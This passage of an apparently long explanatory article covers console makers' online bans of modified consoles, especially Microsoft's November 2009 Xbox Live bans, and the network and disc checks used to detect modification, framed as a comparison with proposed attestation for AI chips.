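# Online service bans against modified game consoles, and the comparison with attestation for AI chips

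## Modified consoles and the move from prevention to bans

Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo, the three main makers of game consoles today, build their consoles to start only games and system software they have approved, and some owners have always looked for ways around this restriction. A modified console is one that can run unapproved software because someone has changed its hardware, firmware (the built-in software that runs a component) or system software, or uses it with an unauthorized device. Makers first tried to make modification impossible. When that failed, they began to look for modified consoles connecting to their online services and refuse them access. The best-known case is the wave of bans on Microsoft's Xbox Live service in November 2009. The practice has since drawn some interest outside gaming, because several proposals for governing AI would require AI chips to prove their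 identity, state or location before they get cloud services or a license to run.

### Why makers care what a console runs

The usual explanation starts with the console's price. Makers have traditionally launched consoles at slim margins, sometimes at a loss, and planned to make up the difference on games and other spending, as TechRadar's *'Every price rise this generation has been a test'* recounted in November 2026. They earn money from their own games and from a cut of other companies' games, which Axios' *Gaming console losses are a hot topic at Epic v. Apple trial* (2021) put at a standard 30%. Copied games bring in neither, so if the maker sold the console at a loss, an owner who plays only copies leaves it worse off than if it had not made the sale.

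It is not settled whether console makers lose money on hardware. In the 2021 court case between Apple and the game publisher Epic Games, Xbox executive Lori Wright testified that Microsoft sold its consoles at a loss and had never earned a profit on one, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Microsoft says it has never made a profit*. Apple asked the court to find Wright not credible because no documents backed the claim, but Microsoft stood by the testimony. In a 2019 analysis disclosed at the trial, Microsoft estimated that Sony was taking a 34% loss on hardware late in the life of the PlayStation 4, while Nintendo made 6% on the Switch. These are a competitor's guesses, and the Sony figure is hard to reconcile with analyst David Gibson's statement to Axios that Sony's consoles lose money for most of their life but turn profitable at the end.

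Recent statements by Nintendo and Sony suggest that they do not heavily subsidize their consoles. Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, told investors in February 2026 that the company has traditionally tried to avoid selling individual units at a loss (Nintendo, *Nine Months Financial Results Briefing for Fiscal Year Ending March 2026*, 2026). Sony told its investors that it does not intend to sell hardware at significant losses, which De Meo (2026), in *A $1000 PlayStation 6 No Longer Sounds Crazy*, took as a hint about the price of the next PlayStation. Microsoft may be the exception. Mahmoud, in *Microsoft is reportedly losing $150 on every Xbox console sold*, reported an insider's claim that the company loses about $150 per machine, even after a price rise planned for August 2026, but Microsoft has not confirmed the figure.

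But a console maker has reason to lock a console even if it doesn't sell it at a loss, because the console is mostly a means of selling other things. Furukawa told the same investors that having more consoles in use would give Nintendo a basis for selling far more software. Envalith's *Sony Group Corporation* puts the revenue of Sony's games division from outside customers at about ¥4,570 billion in the year to March 2026, including ¥2,415 billion from digital games and add-ons and ¥763 billion from network services. Those two categories made up roughly 70% of the total. Hardware made up less than a third, and that category also includes boxed copies of Sony's own games. These figures are revenues, not profits.

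Cheating in online games gives console makers a reason besides piracy to act against modified consoles. Customers who pay to play against strangers expect everyone to be running the same game. An owner who can run unapproved code can put them at a disadvantage by running an altered copy, such as one that shows opponents through walls. Cheaters may have bought all their games, and other owners may modify a console only to run "homebrew", programs that hobbyists write for themselves, without cheating or pirating anything.

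### Three kinds of modification

The simplest relevant modification changed only the firmware in the console's disc drive. Microsoft's Xbox 360, released in 2005, relied on the drive to report whether a disc was genuine. In May 2006, Hackaday's *xbox 360 dvd firmware hack* (2006) described replacement firmware for one make of drive that reported discs as genuine without checking them. The console still ran only software that Microsoft had approved, but this did not stop pirates, because a copied game is approved software. Hackaday's writer regretted that bootleggers had got what they wanted before hobbyists could run their own code. Burned discs are never exact replicas of the originals, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* explains, so the firmware had to imitate a genuine disc's responses, and Microsoft could always devise new checks for it to pass.

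A deeper modification replaces the console's system software, which lets the owner run any program, including homebrew, copied games and cheats. To do this, the owner has to get past a security check. Consoles of that generation checked each program for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the maker's secret key can produce, before running it. *Breaking the console*, a history by the embedded-systems engineer Prado, describes a saved game for Nintendo's Wii in which an overlong name for the hero's horse spilled into memory it should not have reached and let unapproved code run. Sony made a worse mistake on the PlayStation 3. Its signing method needed a new random number for every signature, but Sony used the same number each time, so researchers could work out the secret key from any two signatures. On the Switch, which Nintendo released in 2017, the replacement software is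 called Atmosphère. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported on the flaw that made it possible to install Atmosphère, which the security researcher Kate Temkin and others were working on at the time.

A flash cart is a cartridge with rewritable storage that presents copied games to a console as if they were genuine cartridges. The owner loads it from a computer and plugs it in. The console itself can remain unmodified, so an inspection of its firmware may find nothing, and the owner can remove the unauthorized device by pulling out the cartridge. The data that the cartridge presents can still reveal its use. Genuine game cards carry identifying data, and on the Nintendo 3DS, a handheld console, data from one game could be used for others. The Switch prevents this in online play because Nintendo can tell whether the data comes from an authorized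 card for the right title, according to SciresM, a hacker whose analysis TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is "Unstoppable"* reported in June 2018.

### Prevention, and what replaced it

Prevention means stopping the console from running copied games. Disc checks, signature checks and tests for genuine cartridges are all forms of prevention, and they have to work inside a device that the attacker physically controls. Under the other approach, detect and exclude, the maker leaves modification possible, looks for it afterwards, and blocks consoles that show signs of it from an online service.

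Attempts to prevent console modification have repeatedly failed. The Atari 2600 of 1977 had no lock, and any cartridge with the right connector would run. Nintendo put a lockout chip in the Nintendo Entertainment System in 1985, and a rival cloned it. Sony put a signal on PlayStation discs that ordinary CD writers could not reproduce, but within a year of the console's launch there were dozens of designs for a small add-on chip that faked it. Prado sees a pattern in which engineers reverse-engineer each new measure and then bypass it. The maker is at a disadvantage because it must settle the design before the first unit ships, then sell millions of identical copies to people who have years to study them. A bypass that one person finds will usually work for everyone who owns the same model.

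The published attacks on the PlayStation 4 went through ordinary software, such as its web browser, so Sony could close those holes with updates. An update cannot repair a flaw in the boot ROM, the first code a processor runs when the power comes on, because the manufacturer builds that code permanently into the silicon. Everything that loads later depends on the boot ROM for the first check.

In 2018 Temkin published a flaw of this sort in the Switch's Nvidia chip. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) recommended a correction for new devices but offered no solution for those consumers already owned. Temkin explained, as Kotaku Australia reported, that the factory can make minor corrections to the boot code, but nobody can change it after the console leaves. This is generally good, since an attacker with a strong enough exploit could otherwise change the code too, but it also makes any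 remaining mistakes permanent. Nintendo fixed the flaw in later versions of the hardware, but the millions of consoles it had already sold remained vulnerable.

The Xbox One held out much longer, for about twelve years. Microsoft kept its boot code small, with about 19 kilobytes of it executable, reviewed it heavily and surrounded it with protections. *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, in Semiconductor Engineering, describes the attack that researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed at the RE//verse 2026 conference. It uses brief, precisely timed disturbances of the chip's supply voltage to make the processor skip steps. Two of these disturbances have to succeed in the same start-up, and the odds are about 1 in 10,000 per attempt even after millions of tuning runs. In March, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) relayed Gaasedelen's conclusion that no patch can stop the attack because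 it works on the silicon, though it affects only early units.

I would be wrong to read the Xbox One as one more defeat.

The Xbox One's protection held for twelve years, longer than Microsoft sold the console, so prevention achieved most of its commercial purpose. But a maker cannot know in advance whether its console will hold up like the Xbox One or be broken like the Switch, and once a flaw like the one Temkin found is public, the maker cannot fix it in consoles already sold.

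Unpatchable flaws explain why makers now need bans, but Microsoft was already banning consoles in 2009, years before either of these flaws was discovered. At that time, owners could rewrite the drive's firmware about as fast as Microsoft could revise its checks. When Microsoft introduced a later set of checks, known as AP2.5, new drive firmware easily bypassed the part that ran as a game started, according to GamesIndustry.biz. With both unpatchable flaws and rewritable firmware, the maker loses control of the console but still controls its own servers. Makers did not give up on locks, however. Prado describes the loss of online service as a complementary measure, which is fair given how much effort went into securing the Xbox One.

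The Switch illustrates both approaches. Team-Xecuter, a group that sold console hacks, advertised one that it said would work on any Switch, regardless of its software, and that Nintendo could not stop. SciresM's analysis showed that Nintendo could identify an individual console by its factory-installed certificate when it came online and ban it permanently, though the analysis did not dispute that copied games would run.

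### The terms for testing and banning

Challenge and response is a test in which a server sends a question that only a genuine device should be able to answer correctly. A bank uses a similar test when it asks a caller for the second and fifth letters of a password. The letters change from call to call, so someone who overhears one answer gains little. The lockout chip in the Nintendo Entertainment System was an early version without a server. One chip in the console and a twin in each licensed cartridge generated the same sequence of bits, and if the sequences diverged, the console reset itself once a second. The chips held no secret key, so their security depended on keeping the program secret. Once Atari's subsidiary Tengen had worked out the program, it could make a chip that generated the correct sequence.

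Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running, which a remote party checks. Some banking apps work only if the phone supplies a signed statement that its system software is in the approved state, so a phone whose owner has altered that software fails the check. The server normally includes a fresh challenge for the device to sign, so that nobody can record a valid statement and send it again later. The remote party still has to trust the component that signs the statement, because an attacker who extracts the signing key, or takes control of the part of the chip that uses it, can sign a false one.

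A denylist is a list of devices that a service refuses, while admitting all others. Mobile networks keep denylists of stolen phones, and a listed phone cannot connect even with a new SIM card. Nintendo can similarly refuse particular Switch consoles by blocking their certificates. A modified console that nobody has detected can therefore still connect.

A console ban blocks one physical machine from online service, whoever is signed in on it, while an account ban blocks one user account on every machine. A maker can impose both at once. The account ban matters more to a cheat who owns two consoles, because a console ban would still let him play online on the other one. Someone who buys a banned console second-hand cannot use it online, but their own account still works on other consoles.

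### What a ban cannot reach

A maker that detects and bans modified consoles can withhold only what it supplies over the network: online matches, the digital store, subscriptions and updates. A banned console still plays discs and cartridges. It also still plays copied games, because the ban leaves in place the modification that lets them run.

How much a ban matters depends on the owner. Prado thinks that for people who value online play, losing it outweighs any benefit of running unapproved code. TorrentFreak expected the prospect of a ban to put many people off Switch piracy, though it accepted that some would be content to play offline. Neither estimates how many owners are in each group. Someone who modified a console to play single-player games for free loses little they care about, and the publisher still loses a sale whenever they copy a game they would otherwise have bought. The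 ban may also cost the console maker a little revenue, since the owner can no longer buy anything from its digital store.

A console maker therefore has more leverage when a larger share of its business runs through its servers. Sony now earns most of its games revenue from downloads and network services, so it can withhold a lot. In 1977, Atari supplied nothing after the sale, so when its former engineers later began selling cartridges for the 2600, it could only sue.

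## The Xbox Live bans of November 2009

By 2009 Microsoft could withhold a widely used service from people who modified their consoles. Xbox Live, its online service, had opened in 2002 and had more than 20 million active members. Some had free accounts, and others paid $50 a year to play against other people. More than two out of three Xbox 360 owners used it, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft’s Xbox Live chief on banning modders and browsing Facebook photos*, an interview with the service's general manager, Marc Whitten. Microsoft had been removing modified consoles since the original Xbox, when it cut off perhaps 1% of the online community, according to GamesBeat's *Microsoft boots lots of Xbox 360 “modders” from Xbox Live*. The bans of November 2009 were one round in a series, but they drew far more attention than the others.

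### The earlier rounds

The first reports of bans on the Xbox 360 appeared at the end of October 2006, but they rested on weak evidence. Slashdot's *Microsoft Banning 360 Firmware Modders?* (2006), a reader discussion on a technology news site, linked to an article about an owner who had complained on Microsoft's forum of losing access but denied having modified anything. Replacement firmware for the disc drive had been available for months, and many people assumed that Microsoft would tolerate it.

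One Slashdot reader questioned the story because the owner's profile showed 77,103 achievement points, when completing everything in all 66 games then released would earn about 66,000. The reader also noticed that the owner was playing a game not due to ship until the next day. Others answered that imported games could explain the score and that at least one shop already had the new game on its shelves. The article relied on a reply that neither confirmed nor denied that Microsoft had flagged the account. It remains uncertain whether Microsoft banned anyone for modified firmware that autumn.

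In May 2007 Microsoft itself announced a round of bans, which Jenkins (2007) described as the start of a new policy. A software update the week before had apparently enabled the company to recognize modified drives. Owners of consoles with these drives got an error code when they tried to sign in. Microsoft said it would not automatically ban their accounts, but that they could no longer connect from the modified console, according to CDRinfo's *Microsoft Bans Modified Xbox 360 Consoles From Xbox LIVE* (2007).

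Microsoft justified the 2007 bans as a matter of fair play, citing a level playing field and no tolerance for "hacking or cheating". The published extracts do not mention piracy, but it seems the likelier concern. The modification Microsoft was detecting, replacement drive firmware, did not by itself give anyone an advantage in a match, because the console still ran only approved software. BetaNews' *Modded 360s Banned from Xbox Live* (2007) repeated a theory that owners were copying the game Crackdown because its disc also gave access to a trial version of Halo 3, which players were eagerly awaiting.

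By November 2008 Microsoft was openly citing piracy as a reason for its bans. Larry Hryb, Xbox Live's director of programming, wrote on his blog that the company had acted against "a small percentage" of consoles that their owners had illegally modified to play pirated games. MCV's *Hryb justifies Xbox 360 modding bans* reprinted the post, which put Xbox Live's membership at more than 14 million but gave no number of bans. TechSpot's *Microsoft bans thousands of Xbox 360 accounts* (2008) noted that the bans came within days of the release of Gears of War 2, which many people had downloaded and played before it reached the shops. Copies of Fallout 3 and Call of Duty: World at War had also leaked early.

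*Microsoft bans modded Xbox 360s from Live* (techpartner.news) reports that some owners whose consoles were banned in 2007 protested that they had never modified them. *Microsoft sweep up Xbox 360 pirates in time for NXE* (Williamson, 2008) reports similar protests from owners banned in 2008.

Microsoft kept issuing bans because it could not fix the underlying vulnerability. GamesIndustry.biz explained that the company had bought off-the-shelf disc drives with unencrypted firmware, and that what hackers learned from those early drives helped them defeat later ones.

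### The warning and the launch

Another round of bans accompanied the release of Halo 3: ODST in the autumn of 2009, according to Kotaku. In the week before Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 went on sale, Hryb published a post that the press treated as a warning. But Hryb also wrote in it that Microsoft had already been "actively banning consoles", so it is hard to say on which day the November bans began.

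The post, which CDRinfo's *Microsoft Bans Xbox Live Users* reproduced at length, told owners that modifying an Xbox 360 to play pirated discs broke the terms of use, voided the warranty and would lead to a ban. It also said that a banned console bought second-hand would not connect to Xbox Live.

Modern Warfare 2 came out on Tuesday, November 10. In BBC's *Xbox user*, a player named Raz described waiting months for the game, loading it, signing in, and reading that Microsoft had banned the console. Restarting and signing in again brought up the same message. Raz admitted to using pirated games but said that there had been no warnings and that nobody seemed to have been caught in the previous two years. Microsoft had announced bans exactly a year earlier, and Hryb had repeated the threat the week before, but these posts on a company blog evidently did not reach Raz, who played every day.

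In the on-screen message, Microsoft stated that it "does not provide details about console bans" and that there was "no recourse". The company's published policy listed three grounds for suspending a console: tampering, online fraud, and repeated serious misconduct by accounts on the machine. A banned console was therefore not necessarily a modified one. According to Infopackets' *Microsoft Bans Thousands of Pirated Xbox 360s from Xbox Live*, a spokesperson said that Microsoft had verified a breach of the terms of use in every case in November, but would not discuss how.

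In another statement, Microsoft assured members that they had nothing to fear if they followed the terms of use, had bought a retail copy of the new game, Modern Warfare 2, and played it on an unmodified console. The Escapist's *Microsoft “Unapologetic” For Sweeping Xbox Live Bans* reported that Chris Lewis, who ran the Xbox business in Europe, told Sky News the company was "unapologetic".

The Xbox Live terms of service, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quoted that month, gave Microsoft broad powers. Members agreed that their hardware had no unauthorized modifications, that Microsoft could send software to the console to look for such modifications, and that it kept "complete and sole discretion" over the service.

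### How many consoles

Microsoft did not give the number of bans in any of its statements that month. It told The Register (*Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live*, 2009) that it had removed "a small percentage" of more than 20 million members and refused to be more exact. It referred to a small percentage of consoles in a statement to another British website, which Game Developer (2009) reprinted. These quantities differ because several members can share one console and some consoles never go online.

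On November 11 the BBC put the number banned at up to 600,000 and attributed it only to "online reports", according to a copy of its article in SpeedGuide's *Microsoft disconnects Xbox gamers* (2009). That would be 3% of Xbox Live's 20 million members. The Register found the figure reasonable because 3% is a small percentage. This is weak support, since 1% or 0.1% would also have fitted Microsoft's description.

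The estimate of a million, or 5% of members, came from the trade magazine InformationWeek. GameSpot's *Xbox Live purged of up to 1 million users* repeated it with the caution "If Information Week is to be believed". But later that month, Hackaday's *Recover Borked HDD After Xbox 360 Ban* referred to the "one million consoles banned" as fact.

Both numbers may come from one anonymous person. In the Escapist's forum discussion of Chalk's *Microsoft Denies Banning a Million Users*, one reader posted the text of a little-known blog entry dated November 9. The blogger claimed to have a friend at a call center for Xbox customers. According to this friend, Microsoft had banned 600,000 accounts so far in the United States and Canada, and staff had instructions to "push for a million" by the end of the holidays. The reader was sure that InformationWeek had taken its figure from this blog entry.

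Nobody has confirmed that link, but it would explain why the same two numbers appear in the blog entry and in the press. The entry predates the BBC's report by two days. If the reader was right, the million was a target that newspapers reported as a count, and the 600,000 covered only two countries, though the press applied it to the world. In the friend's story, call center workers were told to reach a quota of bans, which is odd because Microsoft presented the bans as the result of checks on individual consoles.

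Whitten rejected the higher figure in the VentureBeat interview on November 19. "It wasn't a million people," he said, and he told the interviewer to check the claim because it had come from one news source. He did not give another number. Four days later, Alexander (2009) noted in *Amid Class Action Suit Reports, Microsoft Defends Xbox Live Modded Console Bans* that Microsoft was complaining of exaggeration but still had not said how many users it had banned.

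Whitten's denial rules out only the figure of one million. The number could still have been 900,000 or 50,000, and he did not address the 600,000 figure. He also spoke of people, although Microsoft had banned consoles. Still, he had a reason to be truthful in his denial, since the company could expect a lawsuit over the bans and a false public statement might have come out in court.

VentureBeat's interviewer recalled that 1% or 2% of people had used modified machines in the early days, and asked why there were now so many more. Whitten answered only that it was a cat-and-mouse game. If that share had held, 200,000 to 400,000 of the 20 million members would have used modified consoles. This estimate is weak because it relies on a journalist's memory of an earlier period, but the evidence for 600,000 is no better.

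The period any total would cover is also unclear. The Register could not establish whether Microsoft had cut everyone off in a few days or was counting bans since Xbox Live began. EFF thought the number must be large because so many banned consoles had turned up for resale, and GameSpot reported 74 of them in Craigslist's San Francisco Bay Area classifieds. Those listings show that the bans were real and widespread, but we can't estimate a total from them without knowing what fraction of owners decided to sell. The public record supports only a figure below a million, or less than 5% of members, with no reliable lower limit.

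### What a banned console lost and kept

A banned Xbox 360 could no longer connect to Xbox Live, and Microsoft described the ban as permanent. This ended online matches and everything else the console got through the service, including game updates, purchases from the online store and films from Netflix. The console could still play games offline, and Game Developer stated that this included pirated discs.

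Banned console owners kept their accounts. According to The Escapist, Microsoft told the BBC that people could recover their accounts on another, unmodified console. Coverage at the time often confused console bans with account bans. Neowin's *Microsoft Bans 1 Million Xbox Live Accounts* included Hryb's explanation of how members could lose their service for a day, a week or for good, along with the $50 they had paid, but he was describing account bans for threats, racism and other bad behavior. Lewis added to the confusion when he told Sky News that Microsoft would "lock that account down".

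Several reports also described losses unrelated to going online. Digital Trends' *Potential Fix for Banned Xbox 360s* listed three, citing unnamed sources. The console would no longer install games on its hard drive, so they had to run from the disc. It would no longer work as an extender for Windows Media Center, a program for playing a PC's films and music on a television. It would also corrupt saved games and user profiles.

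A longer list circulated among owners. A member posted it in *Banned XBox360 Hard Drive*, a forum thread that Nemo128 started, and introduced it as Microsoft's own explanation, which it plainly was not. It contains warnings in capital letters, calls pirated discs "backups" and includes an admission that "things are still being discovered", so it reads like the work of owners trying to figure out what had happened to their consoles. It is therefore poor evidence of Microsoft's intentions but fairly good evidence of what owners were seeing.

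Microsoft's published statements don't mention these extra losses. The warning, the on-screen message and the suspension policy refer only to connecting to Xbox Live. The evidence for the extra losses therefore comes from owners and the people who examined their consoles.

That case is reasonably strong for the hard drive. Hackaday described how hobbyists had restored the drive's functions, and traced the fault to a record of the ban stored inside the console. Such a record could stop the console from installing games even when offline, which the loss of access to the service would not explain. But Hackaday overstated the effect when it wrote that the damage made offline gaming impossible, since the forum list and the press agree that games still ran from the disc. The ban did not ruin the drive either, since Nemo128 reported that a friend had moved one from a banned console to a new Xbox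 360, where it worked and did not get the new console banned.

There is less evidence about streaming. A banned owner quoted by E-Commerce Times complained about no longer being able to connect a PC to stream media, which agrees with Digital Trends. But according to the forum list, only the Media Center function had stopped working, and owners could still stream video and music through the console's ordinary video library. If so, the owner had lost one way of streaming and may not have known about the other.

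The claim that the account survived needs qualifying, because the ban also affected saved games and profiles. According to the forum list, an owner could download the profile afresh to another console, but would lose any achievements earned on the banned machine after the ban. Saved games that the owner had opened on the banned console would not work elsewhere. *Xbox Live Ban Reaches 1 Million* (2009), a blog copy of a news report, attributes this to Microsoft revoking the console's cryptographic keys, so that other consoles could not read what it had saved. An owner could therefore keep the same identity and purchases on a second machine, but could not build up progress offline on the banned one and transfer it.

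Taken together, these losses made the ban somewhat harsher than Microsoft's public description of it.

### Why the bans came when they did

Most commentators linked the bans to Modern Warfare 2, and GamesBeat saw them as preparation for the rush of players the game would bring. Pirated copies were on file-sharing sites before the release. According to Neowin, InformationWeek speculated that the game's publisher, Activision, had pressed Microsoft to act, but no evidence of this emerged.

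The release of Modern Warfare 2 was an unusually good time for a ban. Whitten told VentureBeat that many people had gone straight to the game's multiplayer mode, and that the game had pushed Xbox Live to a record two million members online at once. For those players, an illegal copy without online access was barely a substitute, and publicity about the bans reached them in the week they were deciding whether to pay for the game.

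The date may have been partly chance. David Hodgson, who wrote guides to video games, told E-Commerce Times that investigating consoles takes time and that the overlap with the release of Modern Warfare 2 was "more a coincidence", although he expected it to help sales of the game. The Guardian reported that Microsoft carried out a sweep every November, according to *1 million gamers banned*, a forum copy of its article. Earlier Xbox 360 bans do not fit that schedule. Microsoft announced bans in May 2007, and Kotaku described others around the release of Halo 3: ODST, which came out less than two months before Modern Warfare 2. The timing of the bans matches big multiplayer releases more closely than it matches an annual schedule.

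Other people suspected that Microsoft wanted to sell consoles. Christmas was six weeks away, and a banned owner would have to buy another machine to play online again, as Advanced Television's *Xbox pirates 'must buy new box'* (2009) put it. Because Microsoft banned the console but not the account, a new machine would restore almost everything, which gave the owner a good reason to buy one. A reader of Williamson's article had already suggested in 2008 that the bans came just in time to boost Microsoft's holiday numbers.

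But Microsoft had used the same design in May 2007, far from Christmas. The design also has an obvious purpose besides selling hardware, which is to keep customers who might start paying for games. If Microsoft was selling its consoles at a loss, as one of its executives later testified, a replacement console was worth selling only to someone who would go on to spend money on it. A few hundred thousand extra sales would still have looked good in a holiday sales report, so the motive isn't absurd, but no document or statement from inside Microsoft supports it.

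Abington IP, a law firm gathering clients for a possible class action, accused Microsoft of "conveniently" delaying the bans until Halo 3: ODST and Modern Warfare 2 were out, so that owners of modified consoles would first pay for the games and their subscriptions. MTLR's *Microsoft Bans ‘Modded’ XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009), a post on a law journal's blog, took the firm's quotation marks around "conveniently" as a sign that it doubted its own argument.

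The chronology counts against Abington's argument about game sales. If Kotaku is right that Microsoft also banned consoles around the release of ODST, Microsoft did not wait for that game's sales to come in. Kotaku also placed the November bans before the release of Modern Warfare 2. Raz's experience shows that some owners found out only on launch day, but others had time to cancel a purchase. The argument also depends on the banned owners having bought their games, when Microsoft was banning them for playing pirated copies. The subscription fees are a better point, since people who pirated games still had to pay those to play online.

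Protecting the launch is the better explanation on the available evidence. It accounts for the leaked copies, Microsoft's statement naming the game, and the similar timing in 2008. Microsoft almost certainly knew that it could also benefit from sales of second consoles, but it could not count on them. Raz told the BBC that the choice was between another Xbox and a PlayStation 3.

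## Detecting a modified console over the network

Microsoft would not discuss how it had identified the consoles it banned in November 2009. Its patent filings and the findings of hobbyists who studied the Xbox 360 reveal a good deal about what it could test, but they are much weaker evidence of which test led to which ban.

Every test is difficult because Microsoft's servers receive only messages from a console, and the owner may have altered the software or firmware that produces them. A modified console can therefore report that it is unmodified. An early check seems to have been only slightly more reliable than such a report. *Microsoft Deploys DVD Version Checking In Fall Update* (Sasaki, 2006) relayed a hacker's finding that a new software update compared the disc drive's version code with a factory value stored in the console. But the drive itself supplied the code, and altered firmware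 can supply the factory's code as easily as its own.

Chen, Courage and Morais (2008) described a more demanding test in *Handling failed client responses to server-side challenges*. They first filed the idea for Microsoft in 2002, the year Xbox Live opened. The server tells the console to compute a hash of part of its own memory and send back the result. A hash reduces any amount of data to a short code, and the code is completely different if even one bit of the data changes. Every unmodified Xbox contained known software, so Microsoft could work out the correct code in advance and compare it with the console's response.

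If the server always requested the same hash, someone could record the correct one from an unmodified console and program a modified console to send it every time. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues proposed varying the part of memory to be hashed, the starting value and sometimes the calculation, so that a recorded hash would be wrong for later requests.

A patent filing describes what its inventors had in mind, which may differ from what the company built. This one is better evidence than most because it names Xbox Live as the intended use and states as fact that every Xbox contained the key to verify that such a test came from Microsoft.

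### Tests of the disc and drive

A factory presses game discs from a master, so the data lies in the same physical arrangement on every copy. For example, two pieces of data that are a third of a turn apart on one genuine disc are a third of a turn apart on all of them. A home DVD burner arranges the same data differently. A drive can detect the difference by timing how long it takes to get from one piece of data to another. *Systems and methods for media authentication* (2003) describes such a timing test for telling originals from copies on computers, DVD players and game consoles, though not on the Xbox in particular.

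Chen and colleagues proposed a simpler disc test for the original Xbox. Its game discs held about 9 gigabytes, but many games were much smaller, and Microsoft filled the remaining space with random data. Pirates often copied games onto CDs, which hold about 700 megabytes, and left out the random data. The server could request a hash of some of that data, which a console playing from a CD would be unable to compute.

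This test fails if the copy includes everything on the original disc. In 2002 the inventors thought the equipment for copying a whole disc was too expensive for most people. In case it became cheap, they suggested manufacturing discs with deliberate defects in unimportant places. The server would have the console read one of those places, and if the read produced no errors, the disc was a copy.

By the time of the Xbox 360, pirates were burning whole games onto blank DVDs. These discs still differed physically from genuine ones, but the console could detect the differences only through the drive, which owners had modified. The altered firmware could skip the measurement and return the result a genuine disc would have given.

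The discs provided those results. An original Xbox disc carries a fixed table of 23 questions and answers, only a handful of them valid, according to xboxdevwiki's hobbyist documentation page *Xbox Game Disc*. Xbox 360 discs had the same weakness. A blogger quoted in The Escapist's *New Xbox 360 Anti-Piracy Measures?* explained that the existing drive hacks worked because the disc stored every question with its answer, so anyone who could read that part of the disc knew them all in advance. The obvious remedy was to send the drive new questions.

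### May 2007

Microsoft announced on May 18, 2007 that it was banning modified consoles from Xbox Live, but did not explain how it had detected them. BetaNews reported that a software update could check for both the modification and a genuine disc. According to The Escapist's *Microsoft Banning Modified Xbox 360 Consoles From Live*, the update appeared to check only the disc. CDRinfo quoted a forum where owners said the bans had affected both makes of drive then in use, regardless of which version of the altered firmware was installed.

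In a comment under Slashdot's *Hackers Dodge Xbox Live Shutout*, a reader gave a more detailed account of three checks that Microsoft was reportedly using. Microsoft looked for an oddity in how altered firmware fetched certain protected parts of the disc, examined the contents of those parts more strictly, and timed the drive's answers, since altered firmware often replied too quickly or too slowly. The reader claimed that hackers had confirmed this with special firmware that observed the checks, but the comment is unsupported, and the reader warned that much of the information from owners was unreliable.

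The same reader wrote that Microsoft could not read the firmware in some drive models, and that many owners of modified consoles had avoided bans, perhaps because the checks ran only while a copied game was in use. If both claims are right, Microsoft could judge those drives only by their behavior, and a modified console would have looked normal as long as its owner played original discs. Microsoft would then have been detecting piracy and inferring modification from it.

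New firmware appeared within two weeks. On May 30, TechPowerUp's *Xbox 360 hackers get around Xbox Live bannings* (2007) reprinted the announcement, which promised that the firmware would defeat "all current and some future" attempts at detection. The next day, Engadget's *Hacked Xbox 360 firmware prevents banning* (2007) described modified consoles as invisible to Microsoft.

The firmware's developers could not have known what Microsoft would try next, so the promise about future checks was just advertising. The claim about current checks is more believable, since anyone who controls the drive can observe what the console sends it. Microsoft announced more bans in November 2008 and again a year later, so it still had some way of finding modified consoles. That doesn't prove its drive checks could detect this firmware, because the banned owners may have been using older versions, or Microsoft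 may have relied on other evidence.

It is also unclear why Microsoft took so long to act. BetaNews wrote that the modifications had been undetectable until the week before the bans. But according to Slashdot, the person credited with inventing the drive hack had said in March 2006 that it was easy to detect. If that was true, Microsoft could have started a year earlier. It may have been collecting evidence in the meantime, or it may not have written the tests.

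### AP2.5 and the value of new questions

Microsoft added new disc checks in a software update in the autumn of 2010. Hackers called them AP2.5, according to Engadget's *New Xbox Dashboard adds updated piracy measures* (2010). If a disc failed, the game would not start, a message about a dirty disc appeared, and the console was flagged for a permanent ban. Owners could avoid the checks by refusing the update, but then they could not connect to Xbox Live.

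The reports from that November were based on what hackers and journalists could work out, and The Escapist acknowledged that the method was not yet clear. MCV's *Latest Xbox update blocks piracy* reported that each new game could carry a different check and that Microsoft could change the checks over Xbox Live at any time. Digital Foundry, a technical publication, said in MCV that this could in theory end piracy on the console. But hackers had apparently already got around the check in Fable III, one of the first games to have one.

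Microsoft soon extended the checks to older games. GamesIndustry.biz's *Microsoft pushes anti-piracy update for 360* lists Modern Warfare 2, Call of Duty: Black Ops and Halo: Reach among them. It also relays a report that hackers might have a countermeasure that froze the console before it could be flagged. If that worked, Microsoft would have had difficulty telling a console frozen to avoid detection from one that had lost its internet connection. Chen and colleagues had recommended giving silent consoles the benefit of the doubt until they had failed to answer several times in a row.

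New questions make altered firmware more likely to fail the test, but only until it can answer them too. Suppose the firmware can answer a fraction *f* of all possible questions, and the server picks *k* of them at random. The chance of answering any one question is *f*, so the chance of answering all of them is *f*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *f* = 0.9, the firmware has about a 12% chance of passing a test of 20 questions and about a 1.5% chance of passing one of 40.

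Most of the increase in the firmware's chance of passing comes from the last few answers. Firmware that has 99% of the answers passes a 20-question test about 82% of the time. Once it has every answer, *f* is 1 and it always passes, however many questions the server sends.

The calculation assumes that a single wrong answer fails a console, a rule that would also catch some owners playing genuine discs. If unmodified consoles answered one question in a thousand wrongly, for instance because of a scratched disc, about 2% of them would fail a 20-question test. On a service as large as Xbox Live, that could affect hundreds of thousands of owners. Microsoft would have to allow some wrong answers, which would also make the test easier for altered firmware to pass.

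Every batch of new questions lowers *f* because nobody has recorded the answers yet, but one person with a genuine disc can find them and put them into a copy that everyone else downloads. GamesIndustry.biz reported in 2011 that Microsoft had periodically sent new AP2.5 checks to consoles for the most popular online games, and that pirates had built the answers into new copies. The checks did not stop piracy, but they made it more tedious, because an owner who had burned a game before the latest questions came out would have needed to burn it again. They probably also caught some people who did not keep up.

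Microsoft then changed the disc format, confirming the switch in May 2011, because its existing measures had not worked, according to The Register's *Microsoft replaces Xbox 360s after disc-format switch* (2011). The new discs dropped a video partition, which freed roughly a gigabyte for games. Their tracks were also packed more tightly, which added very little space but made it almost impossible to fit a complete copy on an ordinary blank disc. The accompanying update restored the factory firmware on altered drives, so owners had to open their consoles and modify them again. Some consoles could not read the new discs properly, and Microsoft offered to replace them. By that autumn, hackers were claiming to have defeated the new format, according to GamesIndustry.biz.

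### Why a secret key is harder to imitate

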